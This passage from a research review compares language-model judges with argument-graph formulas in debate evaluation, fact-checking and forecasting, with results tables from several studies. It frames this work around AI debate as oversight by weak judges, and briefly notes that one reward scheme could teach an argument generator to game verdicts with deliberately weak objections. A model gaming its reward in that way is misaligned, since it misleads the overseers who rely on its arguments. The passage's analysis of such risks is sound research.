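In the debate on performance-enhancing drugs, the arguments determined the verdict. Decider gave a 0.385 chance to the claim that the side in favour would win over more of the audience. Two rebuttals in the second layer weakened arguments against that claim, and its final strength was 0.526, which gave the correct verdict. With the links from those rebuttals set to zero, its strength was 0.492, and the claim would have failed.

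The results for each collection, in per cent, suggest that such corrections were concentrated in one kind of debate:

| Collection | Direct reading | Five votes | Decider | DF-QuAD, deeper graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View | 68.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| DebateArt | 70.2 | 74.5 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR | 58.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| IQ2 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Supreme Court | 77.0 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
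| Wikipedia | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Of the 31 cases the graph method gained over Decider, 22 were Supreme Court cases. DeepSeek did even better than the graph method on Supreme Court cases by reading the transcript five times and voting. The graph may therefore have helped there mainly by adding DeepSeek's judgments to a method that started from Decider's. Han and colleagues tested a simple version of this by averaging the two models' direct scores. The average did worse than the graph method, but they don't report by how much. They also don't break down the results for Text-Judge and Graph-Judge by collection, so readers can't tell whether the links helped in court cases and hurt elsewhere.

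### Predicting winners instead of finding the truth

All these verdicts are about who won, and winning depends on qualities that an argument graph leaves out. *Debatrix* (2024), the source of the DebateArt collection, gives arguments a weight of 3, sources 2 and language 2 in those debates. A judge that reads arguments rewritten by a model can't assess how well the debaters wrote. On the IQ2 debates, *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) predicted the winner from features of the conversation, and compared them with simpler clues such as word counts, applause and laughter. The most useful features were about how the teams interacted, which suggests that audiences favour debaters who engage with the discussion. A graph that gives every speaker the same number of arguments hides that engagement.

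Losing some of these clues could help a judge find the right answer, since eloquence and applause may favour the wrong side. A graph could therefore help a judge find the truth even if it has no effect on predicting winners or makes those predictions worse. The reverse is also possible, and the outcome labels can't distinguish between the two cases.

The set-up also differs from AI debate. DeepSeek both built the graphs and judged from them, so no weak judge received a stronger model's analysis. The speakers were people rather than models trying to persuade a judge. Some outcomes are also public knowledge, so a model may remember how a well-known Supreme Court case ended even with announced results removed from the text. The format of the debate would then make little difference.

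### Marked evidence and known answers

Han and colleagues also ran a fact-checking experiment without debaters, in which the labels record whether a claim is true. Each piece of web evidence counts as an argument, and a model identifies pairs that contradict each other. Another decision model, Jev, scores the credibility of each piece, and the more credible one in a contradictory pair attacks the other. Grounded labelling then determines which pieces survive. DeepSeek reads all the evidence, along with the credibility scores and a list of the surviving pieces, and gives the verdict.

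One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. Jev gave the headline 0.40 and the article passage 0.62, so the passage attacked the headline. DeepSeek answered "yes" from the unmarked evidence, but correctly answered "no" when given the scores and the list of survivors.

This experiment separates scores from structure, which the debate experiment doesn't. On CONFACT, a collection of questions with conflicting sources, DeepSeek's accuracy with ten pieces of evidence was:

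| What DeepSeek read with the evidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.23 |
| Credibility scores | 78.52 |
| List of survivors | 76.72 |
| Both | 80.33 |

The list of survivors, the part that comes from the graph, lowered DeepSeek's accuracy when it was given without the scores. Perhaps a judge needs a reason to accept that one source defeats another. But the percentages imply only about 610 questions, so the 2.1-point gain from having both the list and the scores is about 13 questions. If 10% of the verdicts differed, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the gain could be chance.

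The gain also didn't extend to two other collections, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench. With five or ten pieces of evidence, DeepSeek did better on both without the scores and the list. One reason is that the list often contained every piece of evidence, so the judge couldn't use it to decide which evidence to prefer. With ten pieces, this happened for 73% of the CONFACT questions and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench questions.

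Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses the scores and the list only when at least one piece of evidence fails to survive. With this filter, the method beat plain evidence in all six tests, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. They arrived at the filter partly by analysing the CONFACT results, so a test on new questions would be more convincing. On DeepFact-Bench with five pieces of evidence, the filter raised accuracy from 81.0% to 87.5%. All of that gain came from questions where every piece survived, so the scores and the list had lowered accuracy where the graph added nothing useful. A graph whose links only repeat what is obvious from the speeches could distract a debate judge in the same way.

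### Debaters that read a structured record

Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *HEDGE*, gave the graph to the debaters instead of a judge. Their system keeps a shared record for models that discuss a question over several rounds, usually two that propose answers and one that criticises them. It splits each contribution into short claims and groups them by subject. Within each group, GPT-4o-mini labels the links between claims with terms such as "supports", "refutes" or "depends on". Each retrieval gives a model up to three groups, with up to eight claims from each, and the links between those claims.

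A small network stores each claim in the record, sets it aside for later or discards it. It learned to do this from simulated debates, in which the researchers could see which claims the models reused and whether the final answer was right.

All seven test collections have known answers, so the results measure correctness. HEDGE beat the strongest rival memory system by an average of 5.0 points when GPT-4o-mini was the debating model. The table compares several kinds of memory on two collections, with all models running in AutoGen, a framework for conversations between models. ConflictQA gives the models two contradictory passages, and HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles.

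| Memory | ConflictQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 32.7 |
| MAD-M², which masks doubtful text | 41.1 | 35.5 |
| G-Memory with EquiMem, a rival graph memory | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| HEDGE, every claim stored | 51.7 | 37.5 |
| HEDGE, trained selection | 57.8 | 42.3 |

On ConflictQA, HEDGE scores 8.2 points higher than the rival graph memory, but this lead shrinks by 6.1 points when HEDGE stores every claim. On HotpotQA, storing every claim eliminates the lead. Most of HEDGE's advantage over that rival therefore comes from choosing which claims to store.

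Storing every claim still beats having no memory by 15.2 points on ConflictQA, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of structure either. The model receives only the claims that the system retrieves as relevant, and those would presumably help as a plain list too. Accuracy also depends heavily on how many claims are retrieved. Raising the limit from two claims per group to eight increased accuracy on ConflictQA from 47.6% to 57.8%, but raising the limit to sixteen reduced it to 55.8%.

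By contrast, switching the model that labels the links, from Qwen3-32B up to GPT-5.4, never changed accuracy by more than half a point. The four models tested may label links about equally well, or the debaters may make little use of the labels. Giving the debaters the same retrieved claims with the labels removed or shuffled would show whether they use the labels, but Abaskohi and colleagues have no such control. MAD-M² isn't a substitute because it selects text by a different rule.

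A judge in AI debate would also use such a record differently from the models in HEDGE. Those models contribute to the record, read it and can correct it in the next round, while the judge reads the finished arguments once and cannot ask what a claim meant. The record may also have lost some of the original meaning, because HEDGE's instructions for extracting claims call for removing opinions and expressions of uncertainty.

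### Studies that come close

No other published experiment appears to give a model judge the same debate both with and without its graph, even in 2024 and 2025, when many of the systems that combine language models with argument graphs first appeared. Studies of related tasks, such as predicting persuasion or scoring essays, may include a comparable test.

*ARGORA* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, reaching two verdicts on the same discussion. Several models give main and supplementary arguments, and a formula calculates a winner from the resulting graphs. Separately, a model judge picks a winner from the main arguments and a compressed transcript, without seeing the graphs or their scores. When the two verdicts differ, the system tests whether changes to the graphs would make them agree. Giving the same judge the graphs as a third condition would provide the missing comparison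 between judging with and without them, with little extra work.

*GRASP* also doesn't directly compare judges with and without the graph. Its judges either rank the arguments after reading the whole debate or score how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a formula turns those scores into a ranking. None of the judges ranks the arguments from the finished graph. Sanayei and colleagues already had complete graphs, so they could have run this comparison too.

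In other studies, something other than a judge uses the structure. The system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) keeps a tree of claims and attacks during a debate. The tree records which claims the other side has attacked, so the system can decide what to answer next. The tree may make the debater more persuasive, but the judge still hears ordinary speeches.

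*Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) added argument structure to the input of a classifier that predicts debate winners. It extracted supporting links from 2,606 online debates and counted patterns, such as several statements supporting the same one. The classifier used these counts alongside other features and learned from past debates how each feature relates to winning. A language model that reads a graph in its prompt has to interpret the links without that training, so a gain for the classifier wouldn't show that a language-model judge can use them.

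Other researchers reorganise the text for the judge without drawing a graph. *Debatrix* has a model analyse each speech in order and then judge from its analyses. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, keep only the best-supported reasoning for each answer, because they found that long debates and majority opinion obscure a model's own judgment. Both approaches reduce the amount a judge has to read at once. A graph built from selected arguments also does this, so a shortened prose version of the debate would be a useful control in future tests.

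## Calculating the verdict from the graph by formula

Systems that calculate their verdicts don't need a model to weigh the whole debate, and people can check exactly how the formula combined the scores. But their accuracy is harder to credit to the graph, because much of that accuracy comes from a model's overall opinion of the claim.

### One model argues both sides

ArgLLM, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2024 and published in 2025, has no debaters. It starts from a bare claim and works in three stages:

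1. A model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it, or returns "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument for a side. In a deeper version, it then argues for and against each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. The same model reads each argument beside the statement it responds to and estimates, from 0% to 100%, how likely the argument is to be valid. This estimate becomes the base score. The claim either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a score from the model as well.
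3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, those two arguments would have raised a neutral starting score of 0.5 to only 0.575. The claim must have started at about 0.71, so most of its margin over 0.5 came from the starting score.

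Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning and MedClaim comes from medical exams. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven models:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 |
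| Model rates the claim from 0 to 100 | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Formula, claim starts at 0.5, one layer | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| Formula, claim starts at 0.5, two layers | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| Formula, model scores the claim, one layer | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Formula, model scores the claim, two layers | 73 | 65 | 58 |

With a neutral starting score, the one-layer formula was 5 to 7 points less accurate than asking the model directly. Starting from a rating of the claim instead closed most of that gap, but the method was then hardly more accurate than the rating alone. The arguments raised accuracy by about a point on the first two datasets and lowered it by a point on the third.

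These models are now old, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but GPT-4o, a larger model, showed the same pattern. On MedClaim, it was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 83% with the one-layer formula when the claim was scored, and 74% when the claim started at a neutral value. Han and colleagues' formula also relied heavily on the root's starting score.

### Several models and a separate scorer

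A model that writes and scores its own arguments may repeat the same mistake in both stages. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses different models for writing and scoring. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini each write up to three arguments about a claim and choose which side each argument takes. The system joins the three models' argument trees into one. GPT-4o mini then scores every argument for relevance, factual accuracy and clarity by picking from seven labels, which the system converts into numbers.

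MArgE accepts a claim if its final score is 0.5 or above, while ArgLLM requires a score above 0.5. This small difference matters when a claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments for and against it are equally strong. Its score then stays at 0.5, so MArgE labels it true and ArgLLM labels it false.

Ng and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge ordinary debates between two of the smaller models. One debater defended the correct answer and the other opposed it, and GPT-4o mini read three rounds of speeches before deciding. This is one of the few comparisons between a formula and a judge that reads transcripts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using one-layer graphs:

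| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Formula, three models, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| Formula, three models, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o mini judges debates, average of 12 set-ups | 74.0 | 68.9 | 60.7 |
| Formula, two models, GPT-4o mini scores the claim, average of three pairs | 81.9 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

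The formula beats the average debate by 8 to 10 points when both use two models. But it starts from a score that GPT-4o mini gives the claim before any arguments are counted. Without that score, even the three-model version does about as well as the debate judge. Across all the settings Ng and colleagues compared, having GPT-4o mini score the claim added 13.3 points on average.

The debates also forced one model to argue against the truth, while MArgE let every model argue for its own answer. On TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer against Phi, but only 59% to 68% of the time when they swapped sides. Judging MArgE's arguments as prose would be easier than judging these debates, but Ng and colleagues didn't test it.

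Combining similar arguments from different models reduced accuracy by 0.8 points on average. This is surprising, since DF-QuAD counts a repeated argument as if it were new. Perhaps an argument that several models make independently is more likely to be right, so counting it more than once helps.

The formula takes almost no compute, but scoring the arguments takes far more. For Llama and Mistral, GPT-4o mini read about 4,000 tokens per claim with one-layer graphs and 13,000 with two-layer graphs, compared with about 520 when it judged a debate. Much of this input is repeated because each argument gets its own prompt. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments together would cut the scorer's input by 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

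### Training the scores through the formula

One way to address the formula's dependence on its inputs is to train the models that supply them. Freedman and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B in May 2026. Their graphs have one layer, with any number of arguments on each side. The claim always starts at 0.5, so the model's overall opinion can't affect the starting score.

The scorer can be trained without anyone labelling the strength of individual arguments. It first learns to imitate the scores that Qwen gives when prompted. It then scores the arguments about a claim whose label is known, and DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength from those scores. The target strength is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training program can calculate how a small change in each score would affect the error and adjust the scorer accordingly.

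In the captain's case without the gangway log, the claim ends at 0.40. If the captain did know, the label is 1 and the squared error is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. The error's slope is −0.6 with respect to the score of the engineer's report and +0.6 with respect to the alibi's, so training raises the report's score and lowers the alibi's by the same amount. The scorer can't tell from this label which of the two scores was wrong, so it has to learn that from many other claims with similar arguments.

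Freedman and colleagues trained the argument generator with reinforcement learning. The model writes several sets of arguments about a claim, and each set gets a reward based on the claim's calculated strength. The reward is 100 if the verdict is correct, and otherwise falls as the strength gets further from the correct range. A true claim needs a strength of at least 2/3, so a set that leaves it at 0.40 gets 20. Output that the program can't read gets −1,000. This scheme rewards arguments that lead to the right verdict, even if the arguments are bad. A generator could learn to write weak objections to claims it predicts are true.

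The first test set has 750 claims, split evenly between true, false and uncertain, and the second is AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims. The table gives accuracy for the first and balanced accuracy for the second, in per cent:

| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5 | 45.4 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
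| Formula, every score 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Formula, prompted scores | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Formula, trained generator, prompted scores | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Formula, trained scorer | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Formula, trained generator and scorer | 66.8 | 45.8 |

Training the scorer added 9.2 points on the first set and 5.4 on AVeriTeC. Training the generator alone added 0.6 and 2.0 points, but gave no further benefit once the scorer was trained. Freedman and colleagues suggest the trained generator may have written arguments unlike those the scorer learned from.

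The scorer in the table, which did best on separate validation claims, had trained on arguments written by GPT-5. With arguments written by Qwen, the same method reached only 58.8% on the first set and 41.5% on AVeriTeC, so the gain depends on which model wrote the arguments. Still, the result shows that a formula can match a direct answer from the same model without starting from that model's opinion of the claim, if the scores are good enough.

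### One graph for each answer

The systems above decide whether a single claim is true. *ARGORA*, from January 2026, handles questions with several possible answers by building one graph for each answer that a model proposes. In the main experiments, three copies of GPT-4o mini play experts in different fields, and a fourth, the orchestrator, manages the discussion:

1. Each expert answers the question independently, and each answer becomes a root claim. Only answers with identical wording share a graph.
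2. Every expert agrees or disagrees with each answer and gives reasons, which become supporting or attacking arguments.
3. The experts review the reasons that the others gave.
4. An expert whose reason came under attack can reply, and the reply attacks the criticism.

The system removes arguments too similar to others already in the graph. The orchestrator then rates every argument, including the answers themselves, for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three ratings is its base score. The orchestrator's instructions set 0.5 as the score for an ordinary argument, because the developers found that models otherwise gave too many scores above 0.8. DF-QuAD evaluates each graph, and the answer with the strongest root wins.

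The system compares individual roots and, unlike a vote, doesn't add up those that give the same answer. Suppose two experts choose answer B in different words and their roots end at 0.69 and 0.68, while the third expert's root, for answer A, ends at 0.70. A wins, even though two of the three experts chose B.

The table compares the system's accuracy, in per cent, with GPT-4o mini answering once and with a majority vote of three step-by-step answers. The last column includes a correction by a separate judge:

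| Questions | Number | One direct answer | Majority of three | Formula | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 500 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 500 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 250 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
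| MuSR object placement | 256 | 52.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR team allocation | 250 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

Over all 2,454 questions, the formula was right on about 1,696 and the majority vote on about 1,640, a lead of 2.3 percentage points. TruthfulQA accounts for 29 of the 56 extra correct answers. On MedQA, a majority of three direct answers scored 82.2%, higher than either method.

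The formula's lead disappeared when *ARGORA* repeated five of the tests with five copies of a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The formula and the majority vote of step-by-step answers were each right on about 1,050 of the 1,454 questions. The formula was ahead on three sets and behind on MMLU-Pro and team allocation. Extra rounds of discussion, tested with GPT-4o mini, brought no consistent gain, and three rounds took about twice as long as one.

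### A judge that can overrule the formula

After the discussion, the orchestrator also acts as the judge that reads the transcript but not the graphs. It states its confidence in each answer, and the system converts these confidences into shares that add up to 1. The system does the same with the strengths of the roots.

If the judge and the formula prefer different answers, the system deletes one link at a time and recalculates. It looks for a deletion that makes the judge's answer win and gives a low value of:

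J = JS + 0.05 × C

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the graph's shares are from the judge's. C is the average change in strength across all the arguments, so the second term discourages drastic edits. The system adopts the judge's answer only if J is lower than it would be with no deletion and the judge's share for its top answer is at least as large as the formula's share for its own top answer.

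These conditions make corrections rare. With the standard settings, the procedure turned three wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one, a net gain of two in 2,454 questions. So few changes provide little evidence about whether a judge or a formula is better.

The judge's own accuracy would be more useful, but *ARGORA* doesn't report it. By the paper's published counts, the judge and the formula agreed on 2,318 questions and disagreed on 136, so their accuracies differ by at most 5.5 points.

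Most of that agreement was unavoidable, because on 1,819 questions all the experts gave the same answer and neither the judge nor the formula could choose another. On the remaining 635, the judge and the formula differed about a fifth of the time.

*ARGORA* also tested the correction without the confidence condition or the penalty for large edits. Following the judge then fixed 17 wrong answers and spoiled 23 correct ones. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 43% of the time, so neither the formula nor a judge reading the transcript was clearly better in this test. The test leaves out disagreements that no single deletion could settle in the judge's favour, so it doesn't give the judge's full accuracy.

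### Where the gains come from

No model in these four systems judges from a finished graph, so their results can't show that a graph helps a judge. The comparisons with a model that answers directly also change several things at once. That model sees no arguments, makes one call and applies its own standard, whereas a system with a formula has models write arguments for both sides, makes many calls and follows a fixed rule.

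*ARGORA* uses much more computation than its majority vote, though it describes the two as matched because the vote uses three answers for three experts. When the three answers are worded differently, the experts can make 21 calls before they write any rebuttals: 3 for the answers, 9 for the reasons and 9 for the reviews. The orchestrator then scores each argument separately. A majority vote over 21 answers would be a fairer comparison.

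The counts in *ARGORA* also show roughly where its gain over the majority vote comes from. Choosing the answer with the highest base score, which ignores supporting and attacking arguments, would have been right on about 1,668 questions, 28 more than the majority vote. The graph then corrected 84 answers and spoiled 56, a net gain of another 28. This second gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is some of the better evidence that the arguments and the formula improve on the base scores. But a judge might have made the same corrections by reading the same arguments as prose.

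A researcher could settle this by saving the arguments and scores from one of these systems and comparing the formula's verdicts with those of a judge that reads the same material, once as prose and once as a graph.

### The case for a formula

The strongest argument for a formula is that people can check how it reaches a verdict. In the captain's case, DF-QuAD accepts the claim only while the gangway log scores above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the alibi's strength falls to 0.6, the same as the engineer's report, and the claim stays at 0.5. Someone who doubts the log can therefore see how low its score would have to be to change the verdict. A judge that reads the transcript can explain its decision, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that decision.

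Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side or raising its score never lowers the claim's strength, and adding an opposing argument or raising its score never increases it. In one of their examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument had a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the bad reasoning could correct the verdict by lowering the score to 0.5. A judge model has no such guarantee, so a correction might make it more confident in its mistake.

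The guarantee covers the direction of a change but not its size. For example, if one attacker has a strength of 1, the pooled strength of the attackers is also 1, and removing a second attacker makes no difference. A user could then refute a bad argument without changing the verdict.

A formula also always gives the same result for the same graph. The whole system is less repeatable, because the models may write different arguments and give different scores each time. Over three runs of MArgE, accuracy usually varied by about a point, with a standard deviation of up to 1.9. Individual verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't, since one claim may become right as another becomes wrong.

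The main objection is that the formula's verdict is only as reliable as the scores it starts from. Anyone can check the step from 0.7 for the log to 0.68 for the claim, but the 0.7 comes from a language model and is as hard to explain as a judge's verdict. When *ARGORA* replaced every base score with 0.5, accuracy fell on all seven sets of questions, by 1.3 points overall. The fall was small partly because the experts agreed on most questions, and on those the scores did not affect the answer.

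A scorer that produces more accurate verdicts can also give auditors less reliable scores for individual arguments. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, then checked whether the scorers ranked them in that order. The untrained scorer's rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the trained scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy on the 750 claims. Extra training on such rankings raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on those claims to 58.4%.

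Choosing the formula is also a judgment, and the arithmetic can't justify it. On GPQA Diamond, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy raised accuracy from 45.0% to 48.0% with the same arguments and scores. *ARGORA* used the correct answers to identify the better formula, so a user with new questions wouldn't know which to pick.

A formula would be most useful for AI debate if a weak judge could score single arguments reliably even when it couldn't assess the whole dispute. The results so far are discouraging. In MArgE, combining GPT-4o mini's scores for single arguments from a neutral start gave 58.0% accuracy on MedClaim, while the same model was right 76.0% of the time when it answered alone. However, GPT-4o mini had more knowledge than the models that wrote the arguments, whereas in AI debate the debaters usually have more knowledge than the judge. This makes the arguments more useful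 relative to the judge's prior opinion. A formula might do better there, but none of these four systems has been tested with a scorer that has less knowledge than the debaters.

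## Calibration and agreement between judges

A formula gives a strength along with its verdict. As in the captain's case, that strength depends on the formula, so it is not necessarily the chance that the claim is true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool that builds a graph for a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" and labels its final strength "confidence", which encourages users to read it as a probability. Users can choose between three formulas in the settings.

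### Why a strength is not a probability

Suppose a claim starts at a strength of 0.5 and has no attackers and five supporters, each of strength 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the supporters' strengths into 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969 and raises the claim's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.969 = 0.984.

That would be the right probability under strict conditions. When a claim has only supporters, DF-QuAD simplifies to:

σ = 1 − (1 − τ) × (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₖ)

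This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. So 0.984 is correct if each supporter has an independent 50% chance of being valid, a single valid supporter proves the claim, and the claim would still have a 50% chance of being true if all five failed. Arguments in a debate rarely meet these conditions. If all five depend on the same witness, they are either all valid or all invalid, and the same reasoning gives 0.75. If a valid argument makes the claim more likely but doesn't prove it, the probability is lower still. DF-QuAD gives 0.984 in every case, because the graph doesn't record what the arguments have in common.

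Attackers break the link with probability altogether. DF-QuAD subtracts one pool from the other, and any large pool is close to 1, so two big sets of arguments almost cancel out even when one is twice the size of the other. Quadratic energy behaves quite differently:

| Arguments about a claim that starts at 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter at 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
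| Five supporters at 0.5 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Five supporters at 0.2 | 0.836 | 0.750 |
| Ten supporters and five attackers, all at 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.931 |

The third row is odd if the scores are probabilities, because five arguments that are each probably invalid make the claim look fairly safe. The strengths could still be well calibrated in practice, but only experiments can show whether they are.

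### Brier scores for calculated verdicts

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested ArgLLM on the same three sets of 500 claims that Freedman and colleagues had used, and treated the final strength as the probability that the claim was true. A system that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. These are the results for one-layer graphs when the model simply stated a score for each argument:

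| Model and claims | Accuracy, claim starts at 0.5 (%) | Brier score | Accuracy, model scores the claim (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulClaim | 62.6 | 0.217 | 66.4 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, StrategyClaim | 59.4 | 0.239 | 60.0 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedClaim | 59.4 | 0.243 | 60.6 | 0.274 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulClaim | 68.2 | 0.234 | 73.2 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2 9B, StrategyClaim | 65.6 | 0.239 | 70.8 | 0.240 |
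| Gemma 2 9B, MedClaim | 59.6 | 0.297 | 57.8 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 74.8 | 0.170 | 81.6 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 64.6 | 0.204 | 74.2 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 63.8 | 0.220 | 71.8 | 0.187 |

Letting Llama set the claim's starting score made its verdicts slightly more accurate on all three collections but worsened its Brier scores. On StrategyClaim, accuracy rose by 0.6 points while the Brier score went from 0.239 to 0.324, far worse than answering 0.5 every time. This is probably because Llama's starting scores are overconfident. When the claim starts at 0.5 with one argument on each side, its strength moves by only half the difference between the two arguments' scores, so it usually stays moderate. A starting score from Llama can already be close to 0 or 1.

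GPT-4o mini did better, with its best Brier score, 0.135, on TruthfulClaim. A judge with the same 81.6% accuracy that always stated 81.6% confidence would score 0.150, so the strengths helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. They didn't help on StrategyClaim, where they scored 0.197 and a constant confidence equal to the judge's accuracy would score 0.191. Of all 36 settings, including those with two-layer graphs, 11 had a Brier score above 0.25, all from the two smaller models.

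No judge in the experiment read a transcript or stated its own confidence in the claim, so the experiment can't show whether using a graph produces better confidence estimates than the same model would give without one.

### Where the argument scores come from

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether there is a better way to get base scores than asking the model for them. They tried three alternatives, each of which measures how much ten samples from the model differ. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Eccentricity uses the similarities between samples to place them as points in a space, then measures how far the points lie from their centre. LUQ uses a second model to check whether the samples imply or contradict one another.

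Asking the model gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 25 of the 36 settings, and was never significantly less accurate than the best method. It had the best Brier score in only 18. For example, with Gemma 2 on MedClaim, using two-layer graphs and a neutral start, asking gave 57.6% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.328, while semantic entropy gave 54.6% and 0.244. Lower Brier scores are better, so asking produced more correct verdicts but much worse confidence estimates. Semantic entropy's score was still barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5.

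The comparison put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. Their raw scores don't fall between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. As a result, about half the arguments score above 0.5, however good or bad the whole set is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this probably hurt the methods' calibration. Sampling may also suit arguments poorly, because a true claim can have many different good arguments, so variety isn't necessarily a sign of doubt. The models were small, and each experiment ran only once.

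### Arguments and forecasts

Forecasting is a natural test because forecasters have to give probabilities. In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) check only whether a claim's strength and its forecast fall on the same side of their respective baselines, without converting strengths into probabilities. If the arguments lift a claim's strength above 0.5, the forecast should be above the event's expected probability, which might be 0.5 for a tennis player winning their next match but 0.2 for winning a whole tournament. A strength of 0.6 could therefore fit a forecast of 0.3 for the tournament.

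They applied this rule to 2,923 claims about future events and discarded every forecast that broke it. In one case, Mistral gave a claim a 40% chance, but its own arguments raised the claim to 0.6. The last column below follows from the paper's other figures, which are for graphs with one argument on each side:

| Model | Accuracy, all forecasts (%) | Forecasts kept | Accuracy, kept (%) | Accuracy, discarded (%) |
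|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 1,621 | 80 | 73 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75 | 1,693 | 78 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 1,294 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 1,716 | 80 | 53 |

A conflict between a model's forecast and its arguments is a useful warning, especially for GPT-4o mini. But filtering by the model's stated confidence might work as well, and it would need no arguments. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look. The claims came from 595 questions, many with several possible answers. If exactly one answer to each question was right, about 80% of the claims were false, and always answering "no" would match the accuracy of most of the filtered results.

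The rule often conflicted with people's intuitions. In an online experiment, 46 participants saw a fictional forecaster's opinions on the arguments and decided whether the forecast made sense. They agreed with the rule in 96 of 184 cases, and accepted 76 of the 128 forecasts that it rejected. People who see a strength next to a claim may therefore not draw the conclusion the formula's designers expect.

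A second paper, *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025), combines graphs from several models and handles repetition by merging arguments that have similar texts and the same effect on the same target. The merged argument gets the average or the highest of the original scores. Five rewordings of one supporting argument, each scored 0.5, would become a single supporter, and the claim's final score would be 0.75 instead of 0.984. However, similar wording is only a rough guide to shared evidence, so the method might merge two witnesses' independent reports of the same leak and keep apart two arguments that rely on the same faulty logbook.

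Combining graphs from different models sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it sharply. With two-layer graphs and a neutral start, Llama 3 judged 63% of the 2,923 claims correctly and Mixtral 56%, but combining their graphs and averaging the scores lowered accuracy to 43%. Gorur and colleagues suggest that irrelevant arguments in the second layer often caused such losses.

The main results in both forecasting papers are accuracies, not Brier scores, so they say little about calibration.

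### When the model is already confident

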